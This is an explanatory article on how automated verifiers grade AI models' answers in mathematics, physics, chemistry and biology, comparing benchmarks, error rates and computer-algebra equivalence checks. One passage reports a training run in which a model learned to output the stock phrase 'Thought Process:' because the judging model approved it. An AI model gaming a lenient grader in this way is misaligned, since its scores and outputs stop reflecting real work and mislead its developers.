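# Why automated graders judge mathematics and physics answers less reliably than answers in other sciences

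## What it means to grade an answer against a reference

Answer verification is the step in testing or training an AI model at which software decides whether the model's answer is correct. Developers test language models on large sets of questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and other subjects, which produce too many answers for people to read. The makers of a test therefore store with each question a reference answer, which they take to be correct. Together, these reference answers form the test's answer key. A program called a verifier, or grader, compares the model's answer with the reference answer. It does not need to be able to solve the question, but it must make an equivalence judgement, which means deciding whether two answers that may look quite different are the same answer to the question.

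In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that verifiers were less accurate in mathematics and physics than in chemistry and biology, and attributed the difference mainly to algebra. Whether this explanation is correct matters to anyone who compares a model's physics and biology scores or trains a model on both subjects.

### One answer, from question to verdict

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem on which a verifier misgraded the answer. The problem is to find the number of points inside a convex n-sided polygon where its diagonals cross, given that no three diagonals meet at the same interior point. Each crossing corresponds to one choice of four corners, so the reference answer is C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four things from n. The model answered n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is the same quantity written out, but the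 verifier marked it wrong.

In the test set of Zheng and colleagues, the average response is 2,980 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and the average answer is 25, so the verifier must first extract the final answer. Usually the prompt asks the model to finish with a fixed phrase, or to put its answer in a box with a typesetting command, and the verifier searches for that. Next it parses the extracted text, turning a string of characters into a fraction, an interval, a matrix or an expression in n. It then compares the result with the reference answer. The simplest method checks whether the two strings match. A better one checks whether two numbers agree within a tolerance, the largest difference the grader will accept, or uses computer algebra to test whether one expression minus the other simplifies to zero. The verifier outputs 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

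*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as a function of the response, the reference answer and, optionally, the question. Leaving out the question can lead to a wrong grade, as another of Huang and colleagues' examples shows. The problem asks for an angle, the reference answer is π/4, and the model gives 45°. Without the degree sign, the two numbers are about 0.785 and 45. Someone who knows that the question is about an angle will accept either form.

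Any of the steps can fail, and the failures add up. The company Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used to run a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its old mathematics grader required every response to end with one prescribed sentence, and it extracted nothing when a model wrote that someone "has 5 cars" with the 5 boxed. It could not parse "100%", and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers and "k = 1" and "1" as different answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company replaced the grader and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. On a set of 1,324 hard problems, the average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points, although none of the models had become better at mathematics. The DeepSeek family's scores almost tripled because those models box their answers, which the old grader could not read.

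### Two kinds of grader and two kinds of error

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The two main kinds of verifier tend to do poorly on different measures.

A rule-based verifier is fixed code that extracts text, compares numbers and does computer algebra. It seldom accepts a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues ran three popular verifiers on responses to four sets of mathematics problems and found that at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Recall, the share of correct answers that the verifiers accepted, ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. On a collection of general science questions, which included physics, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. These verifiers did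 better on mathematics, as expected, since people had written their rules with mathematics in mind.

Some of the lost recall has little to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four common rule-based verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one verifier, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures; a full stop after the expression was enough to cause a rejection. Xin also found that one verifier wrongly accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000, because it used a tolerance of one part in ten thousand.

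A model-based verifier is a language model. In the version that Huang and colleagues used to label their data, the prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and the model must explain step by step whether the two answers express the same thing, then finish with a 1 or a 0. A capable model can recognise a binomial coefficient written out as a product, and it does not reject a correct answer because of a full stop. It is slower and costs more than a rule-based verifier, and it often errs by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a comparison on 500 mathematics problems in which a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Not all models lean towards acceptance, and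 the survey cites one that leans towards rejection. Many developers run the rules first and use a model to check only the answers that the rules reject, which raised recall by about three points in Huang and colleagues' tests.

### What the verdicts are for

One use of the verifier's grades is to calculate a benchmark score, the percentage of a test's questions that a model answers correctly. The other is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a question several times, the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. No person needs to read the responses, so this can continue for millions of attempts.

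Grading errors harm training in two ways. A common training method compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns 0. False negatives create such groups. In one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based verifier found no correct attempt for about 50% of the questions, but a more careful check by language models found none for only 35%. The model had therefore solved about 15% of the questions at least once without getting credit. False positives can be worse, because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judging model tended to approve stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs eventually consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

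### How grading errors turn into a wrong score

The measured score depends on the true one in a simple way. Correct answers count if the verifier recognises them, and wrong answers count if they slip through:

measured score = true accuracy × recall + (1 − true accuracy) × false-positive rate

The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

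Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in each of two disciplines. The verifier accepts 85% of correct answers in the first discipline and 97% in the second, and it accepts 5% of wrong answers in both. The model's measured score is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 69.0% in the first discipline and 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 78.6% in the second. The model appears nearly ten points weaker in the first discipline, but the verifier causes the entire gap.

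The false-positive term is the same in both sums, so the gap is the true accuracy times the difference in recall, here 0.80 × 12 points. The gap therefore grows as models improve. A model with a true accuracy of 10% would show a gap of 1.2 points, which most people would ignore, and a perfect model would show the full 12. With these error rates, the first discipline's measured score is also too high when true accuracy is below 25% and too low when it is above 25%. At 10% true accuracy, for example, the measured score is 13%, because most answers are wrong and the verifier accepts some of them.

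Anyone who knows the two rates can correct the measured score by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. For the first discipline that is (0.69 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 80% again. Estimating the rates requires a sample of answers graded by people, and the rates can differ from one answering model to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on mathematics questions where the first was actually 0.3 points ahead. Based on uncorrected verdicts from two judging models, it appeared to be 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, and in both cases the margin of error excluded a tie.

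Published figures are also easy to mistake for a different rate. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of some 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected were correct. That percentage alone does not determine the verifier's recall, which is the share of all correct answers that it accepted.

### Three things "hard" can mean

How hard a mathematics question is for AI to solve has little to do with how hard the answer is to grade. One of the top-difficulty problems that Hugging Face used defines an unfamiliar operation # by three rules and asks for the value of 11 # 5. Solving it takes some thought, but the answer is 71, and once a verifier has found the number in the response, there is almost nothing left to get wrong.

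Comparing an answer with a reference is hard when the answer can be written in many forms. This can happen even with an easy question, such as a routine trigonometry exercise whose answer is 45°. Harder questions do often have answers that are harder to compare. In Huang and colleagues' study, rule-based verifiers had a recall of 0.92 to 0.95 on an older mathematics test and only 0.78 to 0.88 on a more challenging one. But a hard question can also have an answer that is easy to compare, such as 71.

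Judging an answer is usually harder without a reference. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had language models judge 2,000 responses, half of them correct, with and without the reference answer in the prompt. Without it, the best judge's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and every model except the smallest lost between 5.6 and 19 points. A judge without a reference has to do at least part of the solving, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how hard answers are to compare. Sometimes, though, an answer is easy to check directly, and the reference leads to the wrong verdict. If a question asks for a prime factor of 8,051 and the answer key has 83, a comparison with the key rejects 97, but a single division shows that 97 is also right, since 83 × 97 = 8,051.

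### The argument about mathematics and physics

The claim of Zheng and colleagues concerns comparison with a reference. It has three steps.

1. Verifiers score lower on answers in mathematics and physics than on answers in chemistry and biology.
2. The main cause is the complex transformations that separate equivalent answers in mathematics and physics, such as factorising an expression or expanding a function as a Taylor series (a sum of powers).
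3. Each discipline therefore needs a verifier suited to it.

The first step is a measurement on a test called SCI-VerifyBench, which scores a verifier by accuracy, the share of responses on which it agrees with the human verdict. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. A verifier that is 80% accurate on a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers might accept 60% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly would then get a measured score of 48%. But the verifier might instead accept all the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and the same model would get 88%. So even if the first step is true, models don't necessarily look worse at mathematics and physics than they are.

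The second step is a causal claim, which a table of scores by subject cannot establish. If it is true, verifiers should fail mostly on answers that take algebra to compare with the reference, and more often as the algebra gets longer. Units, rounding, ambiguous questions and errors in the answer key should account for less of the gap than algebra does. The third step also assumes that one verifier cannot learn the conventions of every discipline. It depends, too, on what Zheng and colleagues mean by "verifiers tailored to each discipline's characteristics", which could be a separate program for each subject or a single program trained on all of them.

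## How well verifiers judge answers in each discipline

The first step of the argument is that verifiers are less accurate in mathematics and physics than in chemistry and biology. The evidence for this is fairly good in mathematics, but two benchmarks give opposite results for physics. The same verifier judges physics answers barely better than chance on one benchmark and gets more than 90% right on the other.

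### How Zheng and colleagues built their test

SCI-VerifyBench is a benchmark for verifiers rather than for the models that solve questions. Zheng and colleagues started with about 15,000 questions and their reference answers from existing datasets. The mathematics questions are olympiad problems, and the physics questions are textbook exercises. Many of the chemistry and biology questions are specialist prediction tasks, such as naming the solvent for a reaction or working out how a strand of RNA folds. A fifth category covers general knowledge. Eight language models produced more than 100,000 responses to the questions.

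Verifiers do well when a response looks like the reference answer, so Zheng and colleagues also created harder cases. They had language models rewrite the reference answers to 500 questions per discipline in five ways each. For mathematics and physics, the suggested methods included factorising, expanding, substituting variables and taking a Taylor series. For chemistry, they included replacing a common name with a formula or a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes a molecule's structure. Not every rewrite is correct. One worked example in the mathematics instructions turns the interval from 0 to 1 into the list 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, which a careful grader should reject.

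Zheng and colleagues then had five language models judge the answers and discarded every answer on which all five agreed. They gave each of the most disputed remaining answers to at least two people with a bachelor's degree or higher, and to a third if those two disagreed. They kept only items on which the human experts agreed with each other and, to make the test harder, favored those on which the experts had disagreed with the models. The test has 500 items per discipline, made up of 350 real responses and 150 rewritten answers.

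### The scores and their margin of error

The table gives the percentage accuracy of four verifiers on SCI-VerifyBench. GPT-5 is an OpenAI model from August 2025, and anyone can download the weights of the next two models. xVerify-8B is an older, smaller model trained specifically to grade answers.

| Verifier | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
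| GPT-oss-120B | 78.8 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 75.6 | 62.4 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

All four date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much stronger, so the levels are out of date and the order of the disciplines may be too.

Zheng and colleagues tested 18 verifiers, and all of them did worst in physics among the four disciplines. Sixteen did worse in mathematics than in both chemistry and biology. The other two, both versions of SCI-Verifier, which Zheng and colleagues trained for this task, did better in mathematics than in chemistry.

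The standard error of a verifier's score indicates how much of these differences could be due to chance. For a verifier that judges n items with accuracy p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-5, with 500 items per discipline, that is 1.9 points in physics and 1.5 in chemistry. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.4 points. The 13.4-point gap between physics and chemistry is therefore about 5.5 standard errors, too large to plausibly attribute to chance. The 5.4-point gap between mathematics and chemistry is only about 2.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. For Qwen2.5-72B, the gap between mathematics and chemistry is 1.2 points, less than half a standard error.

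The 16 verifiers with the same ordering all judged the same items, so their agreement doesn't prove that the ordering would hold for other items. If the 500 mathematics items happened to be unusually hard, they were hard for every verifier. The true margin of error is probably somewhat wider than the formula gives, because eight models answered the questions and each chosen reference answer had several rewrites, so the 500 items may come from considerably fewer than 500 questions.

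Averaged over the 16 verifiers that Zheng and colleagues did not train, scores are about 5 points lower in mathematics than in chemistry, and about 17 points lower in physics. Zheng and colleagues write that the low scores in mathematics and physics are "mainly due to the complex transformations required in these domains". But the instructions for rewriting an expression were nearly identical in the two disciplines, apart from an extra line in physics about converting dimensions, so the algebraic transformations they list are unlikely to explain why physics scores are another 12 points lower.

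One possible explanation is that the prompt for the real responses instructed the eight models to put the final answer in a box without its unit. One physics question in the benchmark has the reference answer 7.16 mm. A model that worked in metres and followed the instruction would box 0.00716, and a verifier would have to find the unit elsewhere in the response to judge whether the answer was right. The instruction applied to every discipline, but units matter more in physics than in many mathematics problems.

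The scores also depend on how the experimenter runs the verifier. When Zheng and colleagues tried a second prompt, the total for GPT-oss-20B, a small open model, rose from 70.3% to 78.1%. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025), which calls the same benchmark SCI-Bench, later reported 85.0% for that model. It also reported higher totals for Qwen3-8B (83.9%, up from 74.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (85.9%, up from 82.2%). Most of these changes are larger than the typical gap between mathematics and chemistry. The paper gives only totals for this benchmark, so its results don't show which disciplines gained.

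### A benchmark on which physics is easy

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that covers the same four disciplines and is also called *VerifyBench*, but is unrelated to the one by Yan and colleagues. They collected 3,989 questions from university courses and academic competitions, and had one model, QwQ-32B, answer all of them. Two people labelled each response and a third reviewed the labels. The labelling rules varied by subject. In chemistry, "sodium chloride" and "NaCl" counted as the same answer, and in biology a Latin name was accepted in place of a common one.

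Each cell in the result tables holds two percentages, accuracy first and recall second. Li and colleagues explained this in the captions of the version published in 2026, but not in the 2025 preprint.

Li and colleagues tested 15 verifiers in the setting closest to normal use, where the verifier reads the whole response and has room to reason. Mathematics had the lowest accuracy for nine of them and biology for the other six. Physics had the highest accuracy for ten verifiers and the second highest for the other five, with scores from 86.7% to 97.0%. Some general-purpose models did very badly in biology. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.6%, about what it would have got by rejecting every answer.

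A program that accepted every physics answer without reading it would score 88%, higher than Qwen2.5-7B, because 876 of the 997 physics responses are correct. The share of correct responses is 36% in mathematics (362 of 999), 34% in chemistry (343 of 995) and 45% in biology (112 of 249). These counts are inferred from the rounded percentages, since each recall figure in the physics column, for instance, must be a whole number of answers divided by the number of correct ones. Li and colleagues describe about 1,000 questions in each subject, but the biology percentages and the overall averages both fit a biology total of 249. The biology scores therefore have a standard error of two to three points.

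Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure for such lopsided sets. It averages the share of correct answers a verifier accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50% whatever the mix of correct and wrong answers. The next table compares two verifiers that both teams tested, with balanced accuracy calculated from the counts above.

| Verifier and benchmark | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
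|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, SCI-VerifyBench, accuracy | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| xVerify-8B, VerifyBench (Li), accuracy | 81.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 | 89.2 |
| xVerify-8B, VerifyBench (Li), balanced | 76.0 | 92.2 | 96.3 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, SCI-VerifyBench, accuracy | 75.0 | 61.6 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, VerifyBench (Li), accuracy | 70.8 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, VerifyBench (Li), balanced | 71.5 | 87.9 | 89.4 | 81.7 |

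Balancing lowers Qwen3-8B's physics score by seven points and puts chemistry slightly ahead, but physics is still far from hard for the model. xVerify-8B allows a cleaner comparison because both teams ran it with its own standard prompt. It scores 17 points lower in physics than in mathematics on one benchmark and 16 points higher on the other, so the reversal must come from the benchmarks' items.

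Li and colleagues' figures also show which kinds of error the verifiers make. In mathematics, xVerify-8B accepted only 55.8% of correct answers, against 96.5% in chemistry and 92.7% in physics. It accepted about 4% of wrong answers in both mathematics and chemistry. Under the formula for a measured score, a model that truly answers 80% of questions correctly in every discipline would appear to score 45% in mathematics and 75% to 78% in the other three. Qwen3-8B accepted more of the correct mathematics answers (74%) but also more of the wrong ones (31%), so the same model would appear to score 66%. Both verifiers judge mathematics poorly, but xVerify-8B would understate this model's score by much more.

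### What could explain the disagreement about physics

According to the published figures, sampling error is too small to explain the results, and the shares of correct answers explain only part of why physics does well in Li and colleagues' results. The remaining differences between the benchmarks are harder to separate.

The biggest concern is that Zheng and colleagues kept only answers on which five models disagreed, so their scores measure how well verifiers judge disputed answers but not how common such answers are. They do not report the percentage of disputed answers in each discipline, so the percentages in this example are invented. Suppose that 4% of physics responses and 20% of chemistry responses are disputed, and that GPT-5 judges all the undisputed ones correctly. If it matched its benchmark scores on the disputed ones, it would be right on 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.746 = 99.0% of all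 physics responses and 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.880 = 97.6% of all chemistry responses. Physics would then be easier to grade than chemistry, even though GPT-5's benchmark score is 13 points lower in physics. Li and colleagues chose difficult questions but did not filter the responses by whether verifiers disagreed about them.

Feng and colleagues report how often verifiers disagreed, but only for broad categories. They had three models each judge 1.14 million responses three times. The nine verdicts were not unanimous for 3.2% of the mathematics responses and 4.4% of the science responses. This is weak evidence that verifiers judge mathematics more reliably than science, because three models can agree and all be wrong, and two of the three came from the same family. The "science" category also combines physics with the disciplines that are supposed to be easier to judge.

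A filter of this kind also limits how well the judges used for filtering can score. If five judges give yes-or-no verdicts and never all agree, at most four can be right about any item, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 80%. The five models used for filtering are among the 18 whose scores Zheng and colleagues report, and they average 75% in mathematics, 63% in physics, 79% in chemistry and 83% in biology. The biology figure exceeds the limit, so either some verdicts changed between the filtering and the test, or the filter was looser than described. Still, these models did about as well in chemistry and biology as the filter allows. On a typical disputed item in those two subjects, only one model seems to have been wrong, whereas in physics the five were more evenly split.

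The low physics score could reflect real difficulty, or it could be a side effect of taking the 500 most disputed items from each discipline. A discipline with thousands of disputed answers can fill its 500 places with three-to-two splits, while one with only a few hundred has to include four-to-one splits. If physics had more disputed answers because its answers are disputed more often, the low score supports the first step of the argument, but we can learn very little from the score if the team just collected more physics responses. A count of responses and disputes in each discipline would show which explanation is right, and Zheng and colleagues must have had those numbers when they selected the items.

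The source of the answers also matters. QwQ-32B presumably writes its answers in a consistent style, and a verifier that can handle that style will do well on all of Li and colleagues' physics items. Zheng and colleagues used eight models, and 30% of their items are rewritten answers that no model gave in response to a question. GPT-5 scored below 50% in mathematics and physics on a set containing only rewritten answers. Neither paper reports scores for each answering model with the rewrites left out, which would show how much the source affects the results.

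Finally, the two benchmarks include different material under the same discipline name. Biology in SCI-VerifyBench includes protein sequences and RNA structures written in dots and brackets, while Li and colleagues took their biology items from courses and competitions. The physics items in SCI-VerifyBench come from a dataset that Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, compiled from more than 100 textbooks. Its seven answer types include numbers, expressions, equations, intervals and open-ended statements. Li and colleagues do not say what share of their physics answers are plain numbers, but some answers need algebra to check. For example, one question asks for the path of a particle, and the reference answer is y = (2/3)x − 20/3, while the model wrote the same line as x = (3/2)y + 10. If such cases are rare in Li and colleagues' set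 and common in SCI-VerifyBench, the two results are compatible, and the difficulty comes from the type of answer rather than from physics.

### Mathematics again, and the missing comparison

A third benchmark, VerifierBench, also shows low scores in mathematics. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled its 2,817 items in *CompassVerifier* and tested 19 verifiers on them. Seventeen were least accurate in mathematics. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 66.6% in mathematics and 88.4% in science. The benchmark does not separate physics, chemistry and biology, so it cannot help resolve the disagreement about physics.

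The dataset from Liu and colleagues has its own selection problem. They also dropped answers on which a panel of models agreed, and for three of the mathematics datasets they added a rule-based verifier to the panel. Rule-based verifiers reject many correct answers, so answers in those datasets were more likely to be disputed and therefore kept. Human annotators then helped remove numerical answers for which it was unclear how much rounding error to accept. This makes the test cleaner, but it also removes a kind of difficulty that is probably common in physics.

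Still, verifiers score low on mathematics in three benchmarks, and Li and colleagues did not filter theirs by disagreement. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores.

Liu and colleagues also break their results down by answer type. Multiple-choice answers were the easiest to judge, while formulas, answers with several parts and long sequences were much harder. On sequences, none of the comparison models reached an F1 score of 40 out of 100. (F1 combines recall with the share of accepted answers that are correct, and is low if either is low.) The algebraic explanation fits the difficulty with formulas but not the difficulty with sequences, since checking a sequence means comparing it with the reference item by item, which takes care but no algebra.

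None of these studies reports results by discipline and answer type together, so we cannot tell whether a formula in physics is harder to judge than one in chemistry, or whether physics has more formulas. The most informative experiment would compare the same verifiers across all four disciplines on one answer type, such as single numbers, using unfiltered responses from several models.

Developers' training data does not by itself allow a fair comparison between disciplines, because developers often choose different types of answer for each one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set that is 65% mathematics, 17% physics, 11% chemistry and 4% biology. For mathematics, the developers kept only questions with a numeric or symbolic answer that SymPy, a computer algebra program, could process. They used a language model to grade the science questions and did not restrict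 the answers in this way. Measurements of grading errors on this set might well show fewer errors in mathematics, because the developers had already removed the answers that SymPy could not process.

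## When two mathematical expressions are the same answer

Whether SymPy can process an answer depends partly on how the model typed it and partly on the mathematics. A simple procedure can always determine whether two expressions of certain kinds are equal, but mathematicians have proved that no such procedure exists for a wider class. Most test answers are much easier than the worst cases in that class, and when verifiers get them wrong, the reason is often more mundane.

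### Equal value and equal form

Two expressions have equal form if they consist of the same symbols in the same arrangement. They have equal value if they give the same number wherever both of them have a value. Take these two:

(2x − 7)/((x + 1)(x − 2)) and 3/(x + 1) − 1/(x − 2)

Their forms differ. But over a common denominator, the numerator of the second is 3(x − 2) − (x + 1) = 2x − 7, so they have equal value. (At x = −1 and x = 2, neither has a value.)

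The words "wherever both of them have a value" cover cases like (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1, which agree everywhere except at x = 1, where the fraction is 0/0. Few graders would reject either. But under this wording, two expressions can both equal a third without being equal to each other, unless the question fixes which values x can take. Among real numbers, (√x)² has a value only when x is zero or positive, and there it equals both x and |x|, yet x and |x| differ when x is negative. Physics questions often fix the allowed values implicitly. If x is a length, for example, x and |x| are the same answer.

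Two expressions with equal value are usually the same answer, but some questions also require a particular form. If a question asks for the factors of x² − 5x + 6, the correct answer is (x − 2)(x − 3), but a verifier that checks only for equal value will also accept a response that repeats x² − 5x + 6. It will likewise accept a response that restates an integral instead of evaluating it.

In SymPy, the == operator tests for identical form, as SymPy's *Development Tips* explain, so it returns false for (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1. To compare values, the user has to simplify the difference and check whether it is zero.

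### Canonical forms and Richardson's theorem

A canonical form is a standard way of writing an object, so that equal objects always look identical. To put a polynomial in canonical form, you multiply out the brackets, collect like terms and put them in a fixed order. Then (x + 1)(x − 2) becomes x² − x − 2, and so does every other expression for the same polynomial. This works because a polynomial of degree d in one variable is zero at no more than d points, unless all its coefficients are zero. If two polynomials agree everywhere, their difference is zero everywhere, so their coefficients match.

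Fractions of polynomials are no harder to compare, because p/q and r/s are equal exactly when ps − rq multiplies out to zero. A program can therefore always settle cases like the pair above, although multiplying out may take a while. For example, (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₃₀) fits on one line but expands to more than a billion terms.

Test answers also contain sines, exponentials and absolute values, and the guarantee does not extend to these. In 1968, Daniel Richardson of the University of Bath considered the expressions that can be built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and the variable x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the functions sin, exp and absolute value. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all real x.

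Richardson's proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. This let him turn questions about whole-number equations into questions about whether some function f is ever negative, and no algorithm can answer all of those questions. Since f is never negative exactly when |f| − f is zero everywhere, an algorithm that could always tell whether an expression is zero everywhere could answer them all, so no such algorithm exists.

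The theorem rules out a program that always halts with the right verdict on the whole class, but it doesn't put any particular pair of answers beyond a program. The expression sin 2x − 2 sin x cos x belongs to Richardson's class, and any computer algebra system will reduce it to zero. The expressions that programs can't handle encode hard problems about whole numbers and are unlikely to appear in an answer key. SymPy's tutorial mentions the impossibility result and adds that simplifying the difference between two expressions works quite well "for most common expressions".

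The theorem suggests that a careful verifier will err by rejecting correct answers. All the functions in Richardson's class are continuous, so if two of them differ anywhere, they differ at some rational number. A program can find such a number by trying one after another with increasing precision. The search can't confirm that two functions are equal, because a program that has found no difference may just need to run longer. Likewise, if SymPy fails to simplify the difference between two expressions to zero, the expressions may be unequal, or SymPy may have missed the right transformation. A verifier that has to output 1 or 0 usually outputs 0 in both cases, which produces some false negatives.

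### Testing at random points

A verifier can also substitute numbers for the variables and compare the results instead of doing algebra. At x = 3, both expressions in the example equal −1/4, and at x = 5 both equal 1/6. A response with a sign error, 3/(x + 1) + 1/(x − 2), gives 7/4 at x = 3 and is therefore wrong. Agreement is usually weaker evidence than disagreement, but here agreement at two points proves the expressions equal. Over the common denominator, each numerator has degree at most 1 in x, so two numerators that agree at two points must be identical.

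For any polynomial that is not zero everywhere, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability that it equals zero at a random point. If the polynomial has degree d and the value of each variable is picked independently and at random from a set of N numbers, the probability is at most d/N. For degree 10 and a million possible values, the bound is 1 in 100,000, and with a second independent point it is 1 in 10 billion. The bound does not depend on the number of variables or the length of the expansion, and evaluating the 30-bracket product at one point takes 30 additions and 29 multiplications.

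A verifier that applies this test to the difference between two polynomials never rejects a correct answer and very rarely accepts a wrong one. But the bound assumes polynomials, exact arithmetic and random choices, and graders often lack at least one of these.

A verifier that compares expressions at sampled points can misjudge them if it draws those points from the wrong domain, meaning the values that the variables can take. The answers x and |x| agree at every positive number, so a verifier that draws only points between 1 and 10 will never distinguish them. If x is a length, the two answers are equivalent, but a verifier that draws a negative number will reject a correct one. A less obvious case is arctan x + arctan(1/x), which equals π/2 for every positive x and −π/2 for every negative x.

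Roots and logarithms cause a related problem. For negative and complex numbers, they have several possible values, and software always picks one. The chosen value jumps across certain lines, called branch cuts. For positive numbers, √a·√b equals √(ab), but at a = b = −1 the first is i·i = −1 and the second is 1. SymPy takes the cube root of −8 to be the complex number 1 + i√3, while a school textbook gives −2.

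Rounding can mislead in both directions. The expressions (1 − cos x)/x² and 2 sin²(x/2)/x² have equal value, about 0.5 when x is 10⁻⁸. But ordinary 16-digit arithmetic rounds the cosine of 10⁻⁸ to exactly 1, so the first comes out as 0 and the second as 0.5. On the other side, e⁻ˣ and 2e⁻ˣ differ by only 2 × 10⁻²² at x = 50, and a verifier that ignores differences below a millionth will accept one for the other. (Whether x − x³/6 should count as sin x is a question about approximation rather than equality.)

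Wolfram, the company behind the computer algebra system Mathematica, illustrates these problems by asking whether erf(log 4 + 2 log sin(π/8)) − erf(log(2 − √2)) is zero, where erf is a function used in statistics. It is zero, because 4 sin²(π/8) = 2 − √2. Mathematica's ordinary equality test does not return an answer. A second test, which uses numerical shortcuts, returns true with a warning that it could not establish this rigorously, and Wolfram notes that such shortcuts can be wrong.

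The equals method in SymPy, a Python library, evaluates two expressions at random points and returns None if it cannot decide whether they are equal. Python treats None as false in a condition, so a programmer who writes "if the expressions are equal, award 1, otherwise 0" unknowingly marks undecided answers wrong. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker that avoids this. It tests equations with SymPy while a model is still working on a problem, and its four outcomes are holds, fails, not evaluable and timeout. Only a failure interrupts the model. A grader could likewise treat undecided cases separately, sending them to a language model or a person.

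### How Math-Verify compares two answers

*Math-Verify*, Hugging Face's open-source library, replaced the old grader on the company's leaderboard and uses SymPy for the algebra. If the reference answer is 3/(x + 1) − 1/(x − 2), a model might give the equivalent (2x − 7)/((x + 1)(x − 2)), written in LaTeX, the typesetting language models normally use for formulas.

1. Math-Verify searches the response with a list of text patterns, starting with the most specific ones. If a pattern matches several times, it tries the last match first, and it keeps the first match that it can turn into a SymPy expression.
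2. It normalises the text. It removes spacing commands and boxes, repairs malformed fractions, and strips units, so that "10 cm" becomes 10.
3. It parses the text into a tree. The reference answer becomes a sum of two terms, and the model's answer becomes a product of 2x − 7 and two reciprocals.
4. It compares the two answers as strings and then as trees. This catches a + b against b + a, but not the present pair.
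5. It compares numbers to a set precision and simplifies the difference between the expressions. There is nothing to compare numerically in this example, because x has no value. Over the common denominator, the numerator of the difference is 2x − 7 − 3(x − 2) + (x + 1) = 0, and Math-Verify accepts the answer.

Some developers combine several methods. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for writing code, describes a verifier that rewrites both answers in many equivalent ways and accepts if the two sets of rewrites overlap. An answer counts as correct if either this verifier or Math-Verify accepts it. Together they recognise more correct answers than either does alone, but they also let through every wrong answer that either one accepts.

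### When the parser fails and the algebra does not

Suppose the model had typed its answer as plain text and left out brackets: 2x-7/(x+1)(x-2). Under the usual rules of precedence, this means 2x − 7(x − 2)/(x + 1), which is 17/4 at x = 3 instead of −1/4. SymPy would correctly report that it differs from the reference answer, but a person would probably read it as (2x − 7)/((x + 1)(x − 2)).

The grader that Math-Verify replaced sometimes made worse mistakes. It read 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, the equation of a plane, as the number 0. If it read the reference answer the same way, it would have accepted any plane equation ending in "= 0".

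Besides Math-Verify, Xin tested a verifier that compares answers as strings, then as numbers, and finally with SymPy. It reached a verdict on 87.3% of the rewritten answers and was right every time. On the other 12.7% it crashed while parsing, most often on fractions that were not in lowest terms, which is good evidence that parsing was the weak point in that test. But many of Xin's rewrites changed only the notation, so the perfect record is little evidence of how the verifier handles answers that are several steps of algebra apart. Xin also found that two settings of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX and one that looks for plain expressions, gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. A score "graded with Math-Verify" could therefore differ greatly depending on the setting.

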